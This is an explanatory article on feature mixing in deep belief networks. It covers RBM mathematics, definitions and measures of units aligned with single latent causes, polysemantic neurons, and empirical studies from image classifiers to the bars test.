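# Feature mixing in deep belief networks: why unsupervised units fail to align with single latent causes

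## What is a deep belief network, and what would it mean for a unit to stand for one cause?

A deep belief network (DBN) is a generative neural network. It learns a probability distribution from a set of examples, usually unlabeled images, and can generate similar examples by sampling from that distribution. Above the pixels, it has several layers of hidden units, which are on/off variables that are not in the data and whose meaning nobody specifies in advance. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) introduced the design in *A fast learning algorithm for deep belief nets*, along with a way to train it one layer at a time.

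Hinton's *UCL Tutorial on: Deep Belief Nets* draws a deep belief network as hidden causes with arrows running down to visible effects. Bengio's *Learning Deep Architectures for AI* (2009) describes "factors of variation", such as the position, orientation and lighting of an object, and suggests that each layer might disentangle them a little better than the layer below. These descriptions help explain why researchers often hoped that hidden units would match the real causes of the data. If each unit came on exactly when one such factor was present, a person could tell from a hidden layer what was in the picture. But many hidden units respond to several factors at once, which is called feature mixing.

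### The restricted Boltzmann machine

The building block of a DBN is the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), which has two layers. The visible units v hold the data, say one unit per pixel, with 1 for ink and 0 for blank paper. The hidden units h are also 0 or 1. Each visible unit has a connection to each hidden unit, with a single weight that works in both directions, and no unit has a connection to another in its own layer. (That last rule is the restriction. In a general Boltzmann machine, which Hinton (2007), in *Boltzmann Machines*, describes as a network of symmetrically connected, neuron-like units making random decisions about whether to be on or off, any pair may connect.)

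Every joint setting of the two layers has an energy:

E(v,h) = −b·v − c·h − v·Wh

Here b and c are the biases of the visible and hidden units, and W is the matrix of weights. The probability of a setting is e^(−E(v,h)) divided by Z, the sum of that quantity over all settings, so settings with lower energy are more probable. A positive weight between a pixel and a hidden unit lowers the energy when both are on, which makes that combination more likely.

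The behaviour of a single unit follows in one step. Fix the image v and compare the energy with hidden unit j off and with it on. Switching it on lowers the energy by c_j + Σ_i v_i W_ij, and the other hidden units do not enter, because unit j has no connection to them. The odds of "on" against "off" are therefore e raised to that amount. The same argument works for a pixel given the hidden layer, which gives two formulas:

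p(h_j = 1 | v) = σ(c_j + Σ_i v_i W_ij)

p(v_i = 1 | h) = σ(b_i + Σ_j W_ij h_j)

Each unit takes a weighted sum of the states of the units in the other layer and adds its bias. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts this total into the probability that the unit turns on. Given an image, the hidden units are independent of one another, so a computer can sample them all at once. They are not independent in networks whose connections run only downwards because of explaining away, in which one cause accounts for an observation and so makes rival causes less probable.

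Training means adjusting the weights so that the training images become more probable. The derivative is, in the words of Hinton (2010), in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, "surprisingly simple":

∂ log p(v) / ∂W_ij = ⟨v_i h_j⟩_data − ⟨v_i h_j⟩_model

Both terms are correlations that measure how often pixel i and hidden unit j are on together. The data term measures this when the visible units are set to training images, and the model term measures it when the network runs freely. The weight between them increases when they are on together more often in the data than in the model's own output, and decreases when they are on together less often.

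The trouble is the model term. An unbiased estimate requires updating the two layers alternately for a very long time. Contrastive divergence, which Hinton proposed in 2002, stops almost immediately:

1. Put a training image on the visible units and sample the hidden units.
2. Use those hidden states to regenerate the pixels. The result is a "reconstruction".
3. Compute the hidden units again from the reconstruction, and use the correlation found there in place of the model term.

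This is a crude shortcut. More rounds of alternation usually give better models, and Hinton's guide cites a proof by Sutskever and Tieleman that the rule does not follow the gradient of any function. But Bengio reports that even very short runs mostly move the parameters in the same quadrant as the true gradient. The shortcut works, but an RBM trained this way is not quite the maximum-likelihood model, so explanations of a unit's behaviour based on what "the objective" rewards need some caution.

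### From one layer to several

To build a DBN, one trains an RBM on the pixels, freezes its weights, passes every training image up through it, and trains a second RBM on the resulting hidden activities. More layers can follow in the same way. This helps because, in the formula p(v) = Σ_h p(h) p(v|h), the frozen weights keep p(v|h) fixed while the new layer replaces p(h) with a better model of the hidden patterns that real images produce. Hinton and colleagues proved that an added layer never lowers the expected log probability of the data if each layer learns by exact maximum likelihood, but they point out that this guarantee does not hold under contrastive divergence.

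The finished stack defines this distribution, with L hidden layers:

p(v, h¹, …, h^L) = p(v|h¹) p(h¹|h²) ⋯ p(h^(L−1), h^L)

Only the top two layers still form an RBM. The connections below them point downwards, so to generate an image one alternates updates between the top two layers for a long time, then makes a single pass down to the pixels. To get from an image to the hidden units, one uses the weights in the opposite direction. This upward pass is exact for a single RBM but only approximate for the lower layers of a stack, so nearly every statement about what a deep unit "responds to" describes this approximation.

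The 2006 demonstration used 28 × 28 pixel images, hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units, and about 1.7 million weights. It was partly supervised, because ten label units fed into the top RBM alongside the second hidden layer. After a slow round of fine-tuning, the network misclassified 1.25% of the 10,000 test digits in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The best support vector machine (the dominant rival method at the time) misclassified 1.4%, and ordinary networks without hand-crafted structure about 1.5%.

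DBNs were widely used for a few years after that. Bengio lists applications of deep networks of this family that include object segmentation, motion modelling, document retrieval and film recommendation. In many of these, the unsupervised network only gave a supervised one good starting weights. That role shrank from about 2012, when large labelled datasets, rectified linear units and better initial weights let people train deep supervised networks directly. Variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks took over the generative role from 2013 and 2014, and diffusion models and transformers followed. The tutorial *Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2018) introduces RBMs as something that "used to be among the top methods" for learning without labels. DBNs still have one advantage over their successors for studying feature mixing, because the whole computation of a first-layer unit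 can be written on one line.

### Causes, features and two kinds of unit

A *cause* is a variable in the process that produced the data. If a program makes small images by drawing horizontal and vertical bars at random, one cause is whether it drew a bar in row three. The *feature* is the pattern that the cause produces, here the pixels of row three. A hidden unit is *aligned* if its activity follows one cause and does not change with the others when that cause is held fixed. It is *mixed* if its activity depends on two or more causes. A unit that responds only to the pixel where row three crosses column five is mixed, however simple its weights are, because either bar can darken that pixel.

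Two causes, A and B, give four situations to check. The table shows the probability that a unit is on in each, using illustrative numbers.

| Unit | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with A | .05 | .95 | .05 | .95 |
| Both needed | .05 | .05 | .05 | .95 |
| Either will do | .05 | .95 | .95 | .95 |
| Suppressed by B | .05 | .95 | .05 | .50 |

A test of alignment needs images in which causes combine, because the aligned unit and the suppressed unit have identical entries except when A and B appear together. An experimenter who shows one bar at a time will call both of them aligned and conclude that the both-needed unit is dead.

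A first-layer RBM unit can produce all four patterns, nearly. Suppose the two features share no pixels, so that the unit's total input is its bias c, plus a if A is present, plus b if B is present. Then c = −2.94, a = 5.89 and b = 0 give the aligned row exactly. Raise b to 5.89 and either cause will do. Now keep both weights as they are and lower the bias to −8.83: the unit needs both. Going back to the original bias with b = −2.94 gives the suppressed unit. (The match is not perfect in the mixed rows, where one entry in each goes further towards 0 or 1 than the table has it.)

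A hidden unit in the first layer cannot be on for A alone and for B alone but off for both and for neither. Each hidden unit, as Bengio notes, splits its input space in two with a linear boundary. No such boundary separates those cases, but a unit in a higher layer can produce this pattern.

### What a unit responds to, what its weights look like, what it generates

A picture of an RBM unit's weights doesn't fully show what turns the unit on, because it leaves out the bias. In the arithmetic above, the unit that needs both bars and the unit that needs only one have the same weights and differ only in their biases, so their pictures both show two bars of equal brightness. Because an RBM uses the same weights to carry signals up and down, it is easy to mistake such a picture for a full description of the unit.

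During generation, a unit that either bar A or bar B can activate raises the probability of the pixels of both bars, even if only one bar turned it on. If the image contained only A, other units have to cancel the unit's effect on B's pixels. So what activates a unit can differ from what the unit contributes to an image, even in a single layer with one set of weights.

In higher layers they come apart further, and Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, compared three ways of looking at a unit there:

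- For the response, they started from random noise and changed the pixels step by step in whatever direction raised the unit's activation, while holding the overall size of the input fixed. This is activation maximization, which the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) credits to them.
- For the weights, they followed earlier work by Lee and others and added up the first-layer weight pictures, each multiplied by its connection to the unit.
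- For generation, they clamped the unit to "on" in the top RBM, let all the other units settle around it, and passed the result down to the pixels.

For a first-layer unit, activation maximization returns the unit's weight picture, up to scale. In higher layers, the unit's response also depends on the sigmoids in the layers below. Summing weight pictures ignores those sigmoids, and Erhan and colleagues warn that keeping only the strongest connections can be misleading. Samples drawn with a unit clamped also reflect all the other units that happened to be active. Erhan and colleagues found that these samples, or their average, could look like training examples, while the images from activation maximization looked more like parts of images. They suggested that the parts may describe the individual unit more accurately. The two methods should agree when the clamped samples cluster tightly around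 one image, but they saw no general reason to expect such clustering.

### Measuring alignment

Mutual information is the natural measure when the experimenter built the data and so knows the causes. It is the number of bits by which learning whether a cause is present reduces the uncertainty about a unit. Suppose A and B are each present in half of the images, independently. The aligned unit in the table then carries 0.71 bits about A and none about B. The both-needed and either-will-do units each carry 0.21 bits about A and 0.21 about B. The suppressed unit carries 0.40 bits about A and 0.04 about B.

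A common next step is to match each unit to its highest-scoring cause, sometimes with the rule that no two units may share a cause. The result is easy to read, but it can hide a unit's dependence on a second cause. The suppressed unit scores ten times higher for A than for B, so its 0.04 bits about B look like noise. A better test is to measure the information about B with A held fixed, as the definition of alignment requires. This is 0.10 bits for the suppressed unit, 0.36 for both the both-needed and either-will-do units, and zero for the aligned unit. Holding A fixed also avoids the opposite error of treating an aligned unit as mixed. If A and B agree in nine images out of ten, a perfectly aligned A unit carries 0.42 bits about B without depending on B.

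Some researchers ask instead whether a decoder can read the cause off the whole layer. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, score this for each feature i as

R²_i = 1 − (mean squared error of the decoded value) / (variance of the true value)

where 1 is perfect recovery and 0 is no better than guessing the average. This is a fact about the layer, though, and a layer can score 1 on every cause while containing no aligned unit.

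Nobody has a list of the causes behind photographs or handwriting, so the measures for them are weaker. One is to collect a unit's preferred inputs, either the real examples that excite it most or synthetic ones from activation maximization, and judge by eye whether they have something in common. This misses a lot. For example, activation maximization gives the same two-bar image for the unit that needs both bars and the unit that needs only one of them. In *Diverse feature visualizations*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) objected that such images show what a unit selects but not which changes leave its response unaffected. They searched instead for batches of images that all excite the unit strongly but differ from each other as much as possible. Such a batch should distinguish the two units, because the batch for the unit that needs only one bar can include images with a single bar.

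The other measure is class selectivity, which requires class labels but not knowledge of the causes. A common index is (m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂), where m₁ is the unit's mean activity on the class that excites it most and m₂ is its mean activity over the remaining classes. Classes are a poor substitute for causes. In digit images, a unit aligned with a vertical stroke scores low because it is active for ones, fours and some nines. A unit that needs both a top bar and a slanted stroke may be active only for sevens and so score high, even though it mixes two causes.

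### Polysemantic neurons and mixed selectivity

Later research on neural networks calls something close to a mixed unit a *polysemantic* neuron. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) define the term in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* as a neuron that responds to multiple, seemingly unrelated things. One of their examples, from an image classifier, fires for dog noses and for metal poles. Another, from the language model GPT-2 Medium, fires for commas in lists and for adjectives such as "small" and "tired". In a footnote, they equate polysemanticity with what neuroscientists call *mixed selectivity*, where one brain cell's firing depends on several variables of a task.

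"Polysemantic" and "mixed selectivity" don't match as closely as the footnote suggests. Black and colleagues write that researchers usually find polysemantic neurons by looking at the examples that excite a neuron most and noticing distinct groups among them. For the either-will-do unit in the table, those examples are images of A and images of B, so the unit is labelled polysemantic. For the both-needed unit, they are all images with both bars, which look like one consistent thing, a cross. For the suppressed unit, they are all images of A. All three units are mixed and would count as mixed selectivity in a brain, but an observer would call only the first polysemantic. A network can therefore have few units labelled polysemantic and still have a great deal of mixing.

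A layer can mix features even when it has enough units to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored on two units, one each. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both features, but rotating it back recovers the original code. This is therefore different from superposition, in which there are more features than units and the features' directions have to overlap.

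## What do the units of trained networks respond to?

In 2009, most published pictures of DBN units showed only the first layer. To see what units in the second and third layers respond to, Erhan and colleagues trained DBNs and stacks of denoising autoencoders, all with three hidden layers. Denoising autoencoders learn to restore an image from a corrupted copy. The researchers trained both kinds of network on 2.5 million handwritten digits (distorted variants of MNIST) and, separately, on 100,000 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. The digit networks learned without labels, although the researchers chose settings such as the number of hidden units by how well the networks could later classify digits.

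### Searching for the input that excites a unit most

They mainly used activation maximization, changing a random image step by step to increase a chosen unit's total input before the sigmoid. After each step, they rescaled the image so that its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) matched the dataset average, because extra contrast alone would usually have raised the total. They stopped when further steps barely increased the total.

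Erhan and colleagues searched for the image that most activated each unit, using nine random starts and keeping the best result. Most starts led to roughly the same image, which surprised them because a third-layer unit's response could easily have many separate peaks. They also fed each unit's best image to the other units and found that it mostly excited the unit it came from. Some of the third-layer images from the digit networks looked like rough digits. On natural patches, the DBN's second layer produced gratings and the autoencoders produced corners. Erhan and colleagues concluded that people can interpret these networks unit by unit.

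But agreement among the nine starts is weaker evidence than it seems. For a first-layer unit, the search can only return the unit's own weights, shown as an image, so all nine starts must give the same result whether the weights cover one bar or ten.

Deeper units can have several peaks, but a mixed unit may still have only one. For example, a unit might add the outputs of two lower detectors, one for bar A and one for bar B, so that either bar can turn it on. Because the image's norm is fixed, it can contain one bar at full contrast or both bars at 71% of full contrast. If each detector's output is proportional to contrast, one bar contributes 1 and the pair contributes 1.41, so every start leads to the same two-bar image. If each output grows with the cube of contrast, the pair contributes only 0.71, so the starts split between an image of A and an image of B, and only then would repeated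 starts reveal two preferred inputs. Keeping only the best of nine images would still discard the weaker peak.

Merged images of this sort occur in practice. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a hidden unit in a supervised image classifier whose preferred image was a cross between a yellow dog and a bathtub. Searches from different starting points often produced the same hybrid.

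The best hint of mixing in the DBN came from clamping, in which Erhan and colleagues held one unit on while the model generated images. For second-layer digit units, the samples clustered around one or two patterns, and their average looked like one digit or two superimposed digits. They didn't count how many units produced two patterns. Two digits also don't establish mixing, since a unit aligned with a single stroke would help generate every digit that contains that stroke.

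The clear results also depended on small images. On patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the search no longer converged on a single best image, and clamping a unit produced many different patterns whose average was unrecognisable. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the methods had worked on digits and 12 × 12 patches only because those data are simple.

### Units that track a category

Another approach is to train a network without labels, then show it labelled images and check whether any unit separates one category from the rest. Gregor and Griffin (2009) did this in *Behavior and performance of the deep belief networks on image classification*, using a DBN and 3,859 photographs of 13 kinds of scene. A separate program described small patches of each photograph by their local edge directions, sorted the patches into 1,000 types, and counted how often each type occurred. The DBN learned from these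 frequencies, plus the frequency of patches with almost no variation, rather than from pixels.

To score a unit on a category, Gregor and Griffin set a threshold on its activity and averaged two percentages: the share of the category's images above the threshold and the share of all other images below it. A unit that ignores the category scores about 50%. They used whichever threshold scored highest, then picked the best unit for each category from the third layer, which gave the best results. (For a few categories they picked a unit by hand because its activity looked sharper.)

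They judged six of these units to be relatively good representations of their categories. The unit for the seventh category separated three categories from the rest but not from one another. The units for the last four categories, all indoor rooms, distinguished rooms from outdoor scenes but not one kind of room from another. Random connections gave much more uniform activity, so the pattern came from training.

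The room units are mixed if kitchens and bedrooms are separate causes, but the same units might be aligned with a single cause if the relevant one is being indoors. We can't tell which is true from the labels. We also can't use them to detect suppression, because no photograph belongs to two categories. Picking the best unit for each category leaves the other units undescribed.

The face unit that Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) reported in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* is a more striking example, but it comes from a sparse autoencoder, not a DBN. They wanted to know whether a network could learn, without labels, something like a "grandmother neuron", a brain cell that responds to a single category or even a single person. Their network had nine layers and a billion connections, and it trained for three days on 1,000 machines, using 10 million 200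 × 200 pixel frames from YouTube videos.

The face test used 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces and the rest were random objects. For each unit, Le and colleagues tried 20 thresholds and recorded the best accuracy. They built similar tests for human bodies and for cats. The table gives their results as percentages.

| | Faces | Human bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
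| Best unit before training | 67.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Best first-layer unit | 71.0 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 74.0 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| Best unit after training | 81.7 | 76.8 | 74.6 |

Removing every training frame in which a standard detector found a face reduced the best unit's accuracy on faces to 72.5%, about the same as a linear filter's. So the unit's selectivity depended on the faces in the videos. The unit's response also held up well when small sets of ten faces were shifted, enlarged or turned. This matters for alignment because an aligned face unit's response shouldn't change with the face's position or angle.

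Still, an accuracy of 81.7% means that the unit misjudged about 6,800 of the 37,000 images. Choosing the best unit after the fact can inflate the accuracy by luck, but only by about a percentage point with a test set this large. The accuracy figure doesn't show what kind of errors these were. A unit that responded to both faces and round clocks would score well as long as few of the other images contained clocks. Le and colleagues found good units for cats and bodies too, but they didn't report how the face unit responds to either. The experiment is good evidence that a unit can come to favour one category without labels, but much weaker evidence of how many other causes affect that unit.

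### Faces with digits drawn over them

In *Distinction between features extracted using Deep Belief Networks*, Pezeshki, Gholami and Nickabadi (2013) used images in which two causes occur together. They trained a DBN with hidden layers of 2,000, 1,000, 500 and 100 units on 10,000 faces, 5,000 handwritten digits and 5,000 faces with a digit drawn over them. They sorted the 100 units in the top layer in two ways.

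Pezeshki and colleagues first classified units by the variance of their activity. They showed the network only faces and called a unit a face unit if this variance exceeded 0.1, then did the same with digits. Activity lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25, which makes 0.1 a fairly high threshold. A unit that exceeds it for both faces and digits is mixed, but they didn't report how many units did.

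The second method compared each overlaid image with its digit alone. A unit counted as a face unit if adding the face raised its activity by more than 0.7 on average. This is close to the definition of alignment, because it varies the face while holding the digit fixed. But the method omitted the opposite comparison, the same face with and without a digit, so a unit that a face turns on and a digit partly turns off could be mistaken for a pure face unit.

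They also intervened on the network, which is more informative than only observing it. They fed in a face overlaid with a digit, replaced the activity of each digit unit with its average over plain faces, and ran the network back down to the pixels. The reconstructed faces looked better than when the digit units kept their original values. If most units had carried information about both the face and the digit, the replacement should have damaged the face too, so the DBN had probably separated the two to a fair degree.

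The evidence for this is a handful of pictures, though, and faces and digits are very different kinds of image. The faces came from a database that varies pose, lighting and expression, but the experiment didn't test the harder question of whether the face units kept those three apart.

### Filters learned from small colour images

The networks in these studies all had units that had learned something recognisable, but training doesn't always produce such units. Krizhevsky (2009), in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, trained an RBM with 8,000 hidden units on 2 million colour photographs, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. He first whitened the images, removing the correlations between pairs of pixel values so that the model would have to find more interesting structure. Many of the units' filters (their weights laid out as pictures) were meaningless, with "nothing that could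 be mistaken for a 'feature'". Two earlier groups had similar trouble.

Krizhevsky first suspected that the RBM was modelling fine noise. He deleted the 1,000 least important of the data's 3,072 directions of variation, which made no visible difference to the pictures, but the filters didn't improve. He then got edge detectors by training 26 separate RBMs on smaller images, 25 on 8 × 8 patches and one on a shrunken version of the whole image, with 300 hidden units each. Later, with a faster training program, he trained an RBM with 10,000 hidden units on whole images and got similar filters. He didn't isolate what made the difference, so the initial failure isn't good evidence that whole images are too complex for an RBM.

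Filters trained on unwhitened images went through a long stage in which each one copied a single pixel. Such a unit is mixed, like the single-pixel unit in the bars example. Krizhevsky warns that this stage can last long enough to make learning look finished, but the single-pixel filters later disappear and edge filters form. Some reports of mixed units may therefore describe networks that had not finished training.

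Krizhevsky also let the model learn the noise level of each pixel. This greatly reduced the reconstruction error (the difference between an image and the network's reproduction of it), but the filters became noisier and more of them remained points. A network can thus get better at reproducing images while its units get harder to interpret. Krizhevsky calls reconstruction error a poor measure of how well an RBM fits the data, so this result doesn't show that a better probability model would have worse filters.

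Even a clean edge filter need not align with a single cause, because the outline of a car, a shadow and a painted line can all produce the same edge in the same place. Krizhevsky found that units in a second layer of 10,000 tended to have strong positive weights to first-layer filters that resembled one another, and a few also had strong negative weights to edges of the mirror-image orientation. He took this as a sign of higher-level features, but pictures of the weights are not enough to tell whether those features correspond to anything in the scene.

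### Sensitive to one factor and insensitive to others

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, replaced inspection by eye with a score. For each unit i, they chose a threshold so that the unit "fires" on about 1% of random inputs. They then found the inputs that excite it most, transformed those inputs slightly, and recorded how often it still fired. The score is

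S(i) = L(i) / G(i)

where L(i) is the firing rate on the transformed inputs and G(i) is the firing rate on random ones. With G(i) at 1%, a unit that never stops firing scores 100, and a unit whose transformed favourites do no better than random inputs scores 1.

Some test inputs were gratings, which the experimenters could shift or rotate exactly. Others were patches of natural video at 60 frames per second, and the transformed versions of a patch came from the same part of the picture up to five frames earlier or later.

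In a convolutional DBN, whose units share weights across positions in the image, the score rose between the first and second layers from 68.7 to 95.3 for shifted gratings and from 10.7 to 19.3 for video of objects turning in depth. At a base rate of 1%, a score of 19.3 means that second-layer units kept firing on roughly a fifth of the neighbouring frames. Not all of the gain came from learning, because this network was designed to tolerate small shifts. Depth helped much less in stacked autoencoders, which have no such built-in tolerance. The improvement was reliable across 100 retrained copies at each depth, but deeper networks were slightly less tolerant of shifts and more tolerant of rotation.

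A high score rules out some mixing, since a unit that responds to an object in only one position depends on both the object and the position. But the score doesn't measure how many different objects excite the unit. A unit that fires for dog noses and for metal poles can score 100 if it keeps firing when either one moves. Goodfellow and colleagues also measured the mutual information between units and the object categories in Caltech 101, a collection of labelled photographs, and none of their networks did well. But the training photographs showed outdoor scenes without artificial objects, so the units had little chance to learn many of those categories.

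Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, cites these measurements together with Glorot and colleagues' 2011 study of Amazon customer reviews. He reports that some hidden units were particularly sensitive to one known factor and rather insensitive to others. In the review study, a sparse denoising autoencoder learned from unlabelled text, and some of its units specialised in the kind of product, such as books or videos, while others specialised in whether the customer liked it. Product type and customer opinion are better test causes than scene categories because any kind of product can get a good or a bad review. Bengio adds that the separation was "never perfect", which is why the researchers compared how well the inputs and the hidden units separated the factors. They found only that the hidden units separated them better, so many of those units could still have been mixed.

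Bengio also distinguishes invariance from disentangling. An invariant unit discards whatever it is insensitive to, whereas a disentangled layer keeps all the factors, in a form that lets a simple transformation of a few units predict each one. This standard is looser than alignment, because two units that hold a rotated code for two features would meet it even though each unit mixes both features. He doesn't claim that existing methods always meet even this standard. On one artificial task, a fully disentangled input made the problem learnable, but unsupervised training on the raw images didn't separate the factors enough to help.

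### Single units and random directions

If a layer can store a cause in a combination of units, single units may not be special. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this on two supervised networks, a digit classifier and the photograph classifier AlexNet. They took images the network hadn't trained on and picked out those that most excited a given unit. Then they did the same for a random direction, which is a randomly weighted sum of all the layer's units. In symbols, they compared the images x that maximize ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩ with those that maximize ⟨φ(x), v⟩, where φ(x) is the layer's activity for image x, e_i selects unit i alone, and v is a random vector.

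Both searches returned groups of images that seemed to have something in common. Szegedy and colleagues described one digit unit as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke". If that description is right, either feature is enough to activate the unit. They gave a random direction a similar two-part description. They concluded that the information lies in the whole space of activations, and they questioned whether networks separate factors of variation into individual units.

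Their result also counts against judging a unit by the few images that excite it most. A random direction draws on every unit in the layer, so there's no reason to expect it to follow a single cause. If its top images still look coherent, then coherent top images are poor evidence that a unit is aligned with one cause. This weakens part of the evidence for the face unit, but not its accuracy scores or the test with faces removed from training.

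Szegedy and colleagues judged coherence by eye, from about ten images at a time for the digits, and later work found a difference they had missed. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites evidence that single units match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do. Black and colleagues note that researchers can often find particular combinations of neurons that encode one feature, even where the individual neurons respond to several. The two findings are compatible, because a single unit can match a concept more closely than a random direction does but less closely than a well-chosen combination of units.

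None of this establishes what units respond to in networks that learn without labels. Szegedy and colleagues used the network with the face unit in their other experiments, but did not report comparing its units with random directions.

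## Do the units find the causes when the causes are known?

The studies of digits, faces and scenes did not settle whether a unit had found a cause. Researchers can remove that doubt by making the images themselves from known causes. The standard method is the bars test, which Földiák (1990) introduced in *Forming sparse representations by local anti-Hebbian learning*.

### The bars test

A program generates each image by drawing bars on a small grid. Each row and each column independently gets a bar with probability p. A pixel is black if its row, its column, or both have a bar. Földiák used an 8 × 8 grid with 16 possible bars and p = 1/8, so images contain two bars on average. The most common later version uses a 5 × 5 grid with ten possible bars and p = 1/5, which also gives an average of two.

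Sixteen bars can combine in 65,536 ways, and 16 aligned units would be enough to describe every combination. Finding those units is hard because the bars overlap. Each pixel belongs to two bars, so one black pixel isn't enough to identify the bar that caused it. The pixel where two bars cross is no darker than the rest of either bar, so the image isn't the sum of its bars. Vertical bars also blacken pixels in rows that have no horizontal bar. On the 8 × 8 grid, such a row has on average one black pixel out of eight when p = 1/8, and five when p = 0.625. The main clue that the pixels of a row belong together is their correlation, (1 − p)/(2 − p), which falls from 0.47 to 0.27 between those two settings.

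Lücke and Sahani (2008), in *Maximal Causes for Non-linear Component Extraction*, describe the usual measure of success. After training, the experimenter shows the network one bar at a time and notes which unit responds most. If a different unit responds most to each bar, that run counts as having found all the bars. A model's "reliability" is the share of runs, each from a new random start, in which this happens.

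Reliability doesn't measure alignment. Tests with single bars can't show whether one bar suppresses a unit's response to another, and a unit that responds at 0.9 to one bar and 0.6 to another still passes if some other unit responds more strongly to the second bar. A run can also fail even if its units are perfectly aligned, because two units may follow row one while none follows row two. The recovery rate therefore measures whether each cause got a unit, and we have to look at the weights to see whether units mix causes.

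### Saund's rectangles

The best-known early failure came from images simpler than bars. Saund made nine images of 121 pixels each for *Unsupervised Learning of Mixtures of Multiple Causes in Binary Data* (1993). Each image had a black rectangle in one of three positions on the left and another in one of three positions on the right, covering all nine combinations. The obvious way to describe the images is with six hidden units, one for each rectangle position.

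Saund first tried principal components analysis, which builds each image as a weighted sum of a few fixed patterns. Four patterns plus the average image reconstructed all nine images without error, but the patterns did not show that the left and right sides vary independently. *A Multiple Cause Mixture Model for Unsupervised Learning* (Saund, 1995), a longer version of the work, lists how strongly each image used each pattern. The first pattern has a value of 1.49 for one image, about 0.37 for four and −0.75 for the other four. It is a mixed unit, because these are the values one would get by adding a signal for one position on the left to an equal signal for one position on the right.

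He reported similar results for a Harmonium, an early form of the RBM, and for a feedforward network with sigmoid units. The Harmonium result matters most for DBNs, but it is weak evidence about RBMs because he gave it only one sentence and didn't include pictures or say how many hidden units he used.

His explanation is that nothing drives a unit's weights to zero at pixels that its cause doesn't affect. In all these models, each hidden unit can shift each pixel toward black or white, and the network adds up these contributions. (Most of the models then pass the total through a sigmoid or something similar.) Suppose a unit that detects a rectangle on the left also wrongly shifts a pixel on the right toward black. If the other units shift that pixel toward white strongly enough, the total still comes out right, so the unit's weight there isn't corrected.

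Saund replaced the sum with a rule under which disagreement produces an uncertain prediction, which counts as an error. Six units with random starting weights then each settled on one rectangle position within seven training iterations. They also did so when he flipped a tenth of the pixels at random.

This argument shows that nothing penalizes mixed weights in a network that adds up votes. It doesn't show that such a network must learn them, since six aligned units would reconstruct the rectangles equally well.

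### Few bars and many bars

Saund turned to bars in the 1995 paper. Here a hidden unit can vote for black or abstain, but it can't vote for white. The predicted darkness of pixel i is

r_i = 1 − Π_k (1 − m_k c_ik)

where m_k is the activity of unit k, c_ik is its weight to the pixel, and both lie between 0 and 1. This is a softened version of the logical OR that generated the images. One unit voting at full strength makes the pixel black whatever the others do, and two units voting at 0.5 each make it 0.75.

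With this rule, the model found all 16 bars on the 8 × 8 grid, whether each bar appeared with probability 1/8 or 0.625. Saund chose the second setting to challenge the use of sparsity. Földiák, and later Zemel, had found the bars by training the network to keep few hidden units active at once. That suits images with two of the 16 bars but not images with ten, even though the causes are the same.

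Saund argued for this contrast more than he measured it. He didn't report running the sparse methods on the dense images, or a Harmonium on bars of either kind. We can't credit his success to the OR rule alone, because his model also differed from an RBM in how it inferred hidden activities. It searched for the set of activities that together best accounted for each image, which allows explaining away, whereas an RBM computes all its hidden units in one pass. When he tried a one-pass rule in his own model, it failed to find the causes.

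An RBM can also represent bars even though it adds votes. If every pixel has a bias of −3 and each bar's unit has a weight of +6 to the pixels of its bar, a pixel is black with probability 0.05 when neither bar is present, 0.95 when one is, and 0.9999 when both are, which is very nearly OR. It is still uncertain whether training will find such weights.

### Letting the strongest cause win

Lücke and Sahani used a more extreme rule than OR. In their model, each active cause proposes a brightness for each pixel and the largest proposal wins:

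W_d(s) = max_h (s_h W_hd)

Here s_h is 1 if cause h is active and 0 if not, and W_hd is its weight to pixel d. For bars of equal brightness, this gives the same images as OR. Considering every possible set of active causes would take too long, so the main algorithm considers sets of up to three.

They tested it on the common version with ten bars, using 500 images and ten hidden units. The main algorithm found all ten bars in 81 of 100 runs. A restricted version, which assumes that all causes are equally common and equally large, found all ten in 96. A neural-network version that learns from one image at a time, with a little random noise added to its weights, found all ten in every run.

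For comparison, Lücke and Sahani collected success rates from earlier work, including 27% for Saund's type of model. This seems to conflict with Saund's own report of success, but he didn't state how many runs he had made, and his grid was larger. A model can find every bar in a published example and still fail in most runs. *Occlusive Components Analysis*, a related 2009 paper by Lücke, Turner and colleagues, reports that standard principal components and independent component analysis never found all the bars.

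When the main algorithm failed, two hidden units often represented the same bar and a third represented a faint combination of two bars. This mixing probably happened because there were only ten units for ten bars, so one duplicate left two bars to share a unit. With two more units, all three versions found every bar in all 100 runs.

Spare units don't eliminate mixing, however. In a harder test, 16 bars were each two pixels wide, so neighbouring parallel bars overlapped as well. With 32 hidden units, the main algorithm found every bar in all 25 runs, but some of the leftover units represented combinations of bars, which the model had learned as rare causes. In the neural-network version, the leftover units mostly stayed blank. A layer can therefore recover every bar and still contain mixed units.

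Lücke and Sahani also varied how crowded the images were. With an average of three bars per image and 20 hidden units, the main algorithm still succeeded in 92% of runs. With an average of two bars and ten hidden units, removing every image with fewer than two bars lowered its success rate from 81% to 37%. When they removed every image with fewer than three bars, all three versions of the algorithm failed to learn single bars. The algorithms apparently need some images with few active causes, even if the average image is crowded.

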